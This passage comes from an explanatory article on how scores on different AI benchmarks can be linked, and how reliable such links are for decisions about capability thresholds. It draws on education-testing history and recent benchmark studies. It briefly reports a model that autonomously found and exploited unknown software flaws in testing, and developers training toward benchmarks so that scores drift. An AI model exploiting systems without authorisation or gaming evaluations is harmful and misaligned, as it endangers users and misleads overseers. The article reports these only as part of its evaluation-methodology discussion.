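Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release after the model, in testing, found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The decision did not depend on a linked score, because testing had shown the capability directly and no one had to infer it from a benchmark. Anthropic also says that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model.

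Its biological assessment did depend on a link between two versions of the model. Expert questioning and trials with human participants take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version with its safeguards removed. The company then compared the versions on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had comparable capabilities in the relevant areas. This assumes that if two versions score alike on automated tests, biologists would find them about equally helpful. The assumption may be wrong. On some cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between an early version of the model and the one Anthropic launched, though that early version may not be the one the biologists used.

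Only a large error could have changed the result for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because no expert gave the model the top rating. The result for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, was much closer, and a slightly less helpful version of the model could have fallen short of Anthropic's rule. But Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards without claiming to know whether the model had crossed the threshold, so neither decision required a precise link.

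## How to test a link, and when a weak one is enough

Almost no two AI tests meet the requirements for equating, so anyone who compared only equated scores would have to give up nearly every comparison between AI systems. Regulators and buyers would still have to make decisions, but with less information. Rough links also have a statistical defense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, as if a single ability, or general factor, explained most of the differences between them. If it does, two tests of different skills both largely measure that ability, and it matters less which one a model took.

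### The evidence for a general factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks. One company, Artificial Analysis, ran all the tests with the same software. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of their shared variance. For each of four benchmarks of professional and agent-like work, Zhu then predicted scores from the average of the other 11. The predictions explained 77% of the variance, which reduces uncertainty by 52%, just over the half that Dorans required for a concordance.

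*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used messier data, the scores that developers report for their own models. The table covered 354 configurations and 148 benchmarks, but only 10% of its cells had scores. Lin and Lin withheld whole families of related benchmarks, fitted a common scale to the rest and compared its ranking of the models with the withheld results. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on which models they included.

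General rankings of models are therefore informative, even about benchmarks that weren't used to make them. But a good general ranking can still be wrong about a particular skill. The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models. When the study estimated ability from the individual questions of a chess puzzle benchmark, those estimates had a correlation of only 0.10 with its general scale.

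### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks of the same concept agree more with one another than with other benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 measured capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 measured safety concepts such as social bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended on how the models formatted their answers. They then correlated the two rankings of the models for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

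The capability results mostly support the general factor. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no better than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. The researchers also checked whether a single ability score per model could predict its answers to individual questions on two benchmarks. They measured the chance that a correct answer had a higher predicted probability of success than a wrong one. For capability benchmarks of the same concept, separate scores for each benchmark raised that chance by only 1.2 percentage points.

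By contrast, benchmarks of the same safety concept often had correlations near zero or negative, and separate scores improved the predictions by 3.2 points. The improvement was 6.2 points when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

A benchmark's label could also be misleading. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of scoring format and concept together, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Two cyber suites might therefore agree partly because both use an AI model to grade the answers.

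Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing concepts. Reasoning and knowledge might look more distinct among models of similar general ability, and the newest models from the leading developers are often close in general ability.

### Why agreement can vanish near the frontier

In an invented example, suites A and B each measure general ability plus something of their own, partly special skills and partly noise. Across several generations of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each suite's own part has one of 4 points. The correlation between the suites is the variance they share divided by the total:

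100 ÷ (100 + 16) = 0.86

Now keep only the newest generation, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points. The suites have not changed, but the correlation drops sharply:

9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36

A model's two scores typically differ by 5.7 points, both across all generations and within the newest one. That is small compared with the differences between generations but large compared with the differences between models of the same generation. A link that treats equal scores as equivalent removes 47% of the uncertainty across all generations, but within the newest one its errors are 13% larger than those from giving every model that generation's average.

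The same assumptions give the chance that the model with the higher score on A is also ahead on B:

| Gap between two models on A | Both from any generation | Both from the newest generation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 63% | 57% |
| 10 points | 87% | 71% |
| 20 points | 99% | 86% |

A weak link may be good enough when the gap between scores is large or a mistake is easy to correct. A testing team with time to examine only five of forty models can sensibly use a general index to choose them. Using the same index to clear a new model that scores 3 points below one known to be dangerous would be reckless, because a missed hazard could cause serious harm.

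Real data give some support for this pattern. When Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a larger drop on four older benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onward. The later group had only four models, though, far too few to rule out chance.

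*BenchScope* (2026) reports that the correlation between scores on a mathematics benchmark and a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.68 among 111 models of roughly similar size. The reversal may be specific to that smaller sample, because the correlation was still 0.32 among 3,502 models of known size after adjusting for size.

Two tests can correlate weakly near the frontier even if they measure the same thing, because the models may be so alike that noise decides their order. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) describes a way to check whether this is the cause. Ten audits for social bias ranked ten frontier models inconsistently, so the researchers added six weaker models. Several audits then became more consistent with themselves, which suggests that the frontier models were alike. But the audits still disagreed with one another,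 and even for the six weaker models alone, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone linking two capability tests could run the same check.

### What a link should pass

The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) recommends deciding what a link is for, and how much error is acceptable for that use, before building it. One of its examples is a link that must correctly classify at least 95% of students as proficient or not. A regulator could likewise require a link to put at least 95% of models on the correct side of a capability threshold.

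The models that take both tests should cover the whole range of scores where people will use the link. *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Linn and Kiplinger, 1994) describes a link between state tests and the national assessment that was built from 1990 results and checked on 1992 results. According to the National Research Council, the link could estimate a state's average but was inaccurate at both ends of the scale, with an error of about 0.3 standard deviations near the bottom. Linn and Kiplinger trusted it only for "rough approximations", though they expected much better results from tests designed to a common framework. For AI, errors at the top of the scale matter most, because new models usually score there.

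Whoever builds the link should also fit it separately for each developer or model family and compare the fits, for instance with the RMSD. If a family has too few models for its own fit, they can build the link on the other families and check whether its errors for the omitted family are all in the same direction. On the invented cyber suites from the discussion of concordance, a link built on M's family would predict scores 20 points too low for every model in N's family. Leaving out one member of M's family at a time would not reveal this error, because a link built on the rest of the family would predict the missing model's score perfectly.

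The models left out should include the newest ones, because people will mostly use the link for models that don't exist yet. One can build the link on models released before a certain date and then predict the scores of later models. In the 1990s, statisticians ran a similar test of a link between the American national assessment and an international study of mathematics and science. They used it to make predictions for Minnesota, which had not contributed data to the link. The shares of Minnesota's students who ranked in the top tenth and top half internationally were within 2 to 5 percent of the predictions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one state.

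Testers need to report the error on both tests, not only on the one they are predicting. Ordinary regression treats the scores used to make the prediction as exact. If 10% of the variance in those scores is noise, a true slope of 1 will come out as about 0.9, so a tester could mistake the effect of noise for a real 10% departure from 1. Statistical methods that allow for error in both scores can correct this, but they need an estimate of how large each error is. Testers can get part of that estimate by running the same model several times.

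A link can do well on statistical checks and still mislead. The Council describes a link between the American military's entrance test and the national assessment, based on 8,239 applicants. The checks showed differences of only about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that their scores on the national assessment would not count, so they may not have tried very hard. AI testers create a similar problem if they spend weeks getting the best performance out of a model on one suite but only an afternoon on the other.

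### How many common models a link needs

Costa estimated how many models common to both tests are needed to detect a slope 10% away from 1, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The link between METR's two versions would need about 31, and the link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro about 23. Costa had seven for the first link and six for the second. With so few, a slope had to be about 25% or more away from 1 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

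The comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, close to the slope of 1 that a constant shift would give. But the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, so the true slope could easily be more than 10% away from 1. A study this small is only weak evidence that the shift is constant.

Costa's estimates assume that additional models would scatter around the line as much as the current ones do, and that their old scores would be equally spread out. Doubling the spread of old scores would make the slope as precise as quadrupling the number of models would, and would reduce the number of models needed from 31 to about ten. But METR has little room to widen the spread, because the seven models in its January table already range from about five minutes to nearly five hours on version 1.0. Even all 14 models that METR re-estimated would be fewer than half of 31.

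The estimates also assume that every model is a separate piece of evidence, which is optimistic. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If the 31 models were closely related, the slope would look much more certain than it is. Thirty-one models might also be enough to fit one line but not a separate line for each developer.

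### The Anchor Test Study

Researchers can build a good link between tests from different publishers. In the early 1970s, Congress wanted to know whether Title I, a federal school aid program, was raising achievement. Schools used different reading tests, so the government paid $1 million for the Anchor Test Study. The eight tests it linked made up almost 90% of the reading tests states were giving.

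About 200,000 students took part in the norming phase, which established how a national sample performed. In the linking phase, the researchers gave each student two tests and put all eight tests on the scale of one of them. They could link tests with similar content reasonably accurately. The links were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups.

The study was obsolete by the time the researchers released it, mainly because the tests had changed. Adding a new test would have meant repeating the procedure for that test. Even so, the National Research Council calls the study a model of how to develop a link.

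An AI version would be easier in one respect, because a model can take every suite from a fresh start. Students get tired, and one test can give them practice for another, so researchers can't ask each student to take all eight. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips to collect results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their benchmarks used single questions and answers, though, and long hacking tasks would need far more computing. The harder problem is finding enough models that differ sufficiently from one another. The results might also not last long, because benchmarks go out of date quickly.

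### How links expire

A link can also go out of date even if the tests don't change, as happened in Kentucky and North Carolina after teaching began to follow the state tests. Suppose 60 on a state test originally matched 60 on the national one, and a point on one matched a point on the other. If new lessons raise the average by 8 points on the state test and 3 on the national one, the old link predicts a national average of 68 when the real one is 63. Someone with only the state scores could not detect the error.

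Researchers in Connecticut found that the link between the state's test and a commercial one changed somewhat within two years. They expected the tests to keep diverging because teachers were following the state's standards, and concluded that the link would need to be rebuilt regularly.

AI developers can cause the same drift by training towards a benchmark, deliberately or through leaked tasks. Krakauer notes that AI companies optimize their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that tests of human intelligence lack. If a company's new model gains 20 points on a popular coding benchmark but only 5 on a private cyber suite, a link that was one-to-one for older models will overestimate its cyber score by 15 points.

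An old link can also make a model look safer than it is. If a company trains its model to find and exploit software flaws, the model's cyber score may rise while its coding score hardly changes, and the link would then predict too low a cyber score. Drift may also be less uniform in AI than within a state's schools. Developers choose their own training targets, so a link might stay accurate for one company and fail for another.

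Costa recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so testers can run them on every new version of a test, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's record had a time horizon from METR. Retesting the panel would show whether the tests or the testing software had changed, but not whether newer training methods had changed the relationship between the tests. To detect that second change, testers have to run some models from each new generation on both tests.

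### Data releases, statistical guidance and joint testing

Most developers publish a benchmark's overall score but not the model's result on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish both. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, to show that this is feasible. With data like these, researchers could use shared questions as anchors between two tests. They could also find questions that one developer's models answer unusually well, which may suggest that the answers leaked.

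Published questions can end up in training data. For dangerous capability evaluations, publishing the tasks could also help attackers. Developers could reduce both risks by releasing the results for each question, identified only by number. Outsiders could then check how stable a link was, but not whether the two tests covered the same skills.

Statistical guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3) would help with estimating error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores. Costa explains that the guidance separates an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent.

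If a model solves the same 28 of 40 tasks every time, its accuracy on those tasks is exactly 70%, but its expected accuracy on similar tasks still has a standard error of about 7 points. More runs on the same 40 tasks won't reduce that error. Anyone who applies a link to new tasks needs to account for this error.

National AI institutes could produce the common results that links require by testing the same models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has some of the methods. Costa reports that CAISI has combined item response theory with fixed agent software and computing budgets. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could each run both institutes' cyber suites on the same 30 models. If their average scores on one suite were 65% and 58%, the 7-point gap would come from chance and differences in how they tested. They could measure the effect of their testing methods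 separately from the difference between the suites, and publish the link while keeping the tasks secret.

Joint testing would also make the evidence less dependent on one organization. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, so any flaw in its methods could affect most of them. But institutes that agreed on every detail of a test could all share the same flaws, so they would do better to run some tests under common rules and others by their own methods.

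### Wording that matches the link

Writers can avoid much over-reading by naming the link in the sentence that relies on it. The scores here are invented:

| Connection between the results | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Equated forms of one suite | "Its 62 on Form 2 is equivalent to 65 on Form 1." | "It solved 65% of the tasks on Form 1." |
| Concordance | "Among these 30 models, 70 on A has the same rank as 60 on B." | "A model with 70 on A would get 60 on B." |
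| Projection | "Based on A, we expect about 60 on B, and probably between 48 and 72." | "It has reached 60 on B." |
| Common scale | "P is 8 points ahead of Q on an index of 40 benchmarks." | "P is better than Q at writing exploits." |
| Panel judgment | "Our reviewers judged that it meets our standard for High." | "It would be rated High at any company." |
| Same benchmark, different harness | "It scored 63% with the new software, and its predecessor scored 50% with the old." | "The new model improved by 13 points." |
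| No link | "Each developer reports 70% on its own suite." | "The two models are equally good at hacking." |

For a decision about a capability threshold, readers also need to know how accurate the link has been and which kinds of models nobody has tested it on. A developer might write: "We built this link on 31 models from nine developers, tested in spring 2026. Its predictions of B scores are typically off by 6 points, and its average error for any one developer's models is at most 3 points. We have not checked it on models released since then, or on any model that scored above 80 on A."
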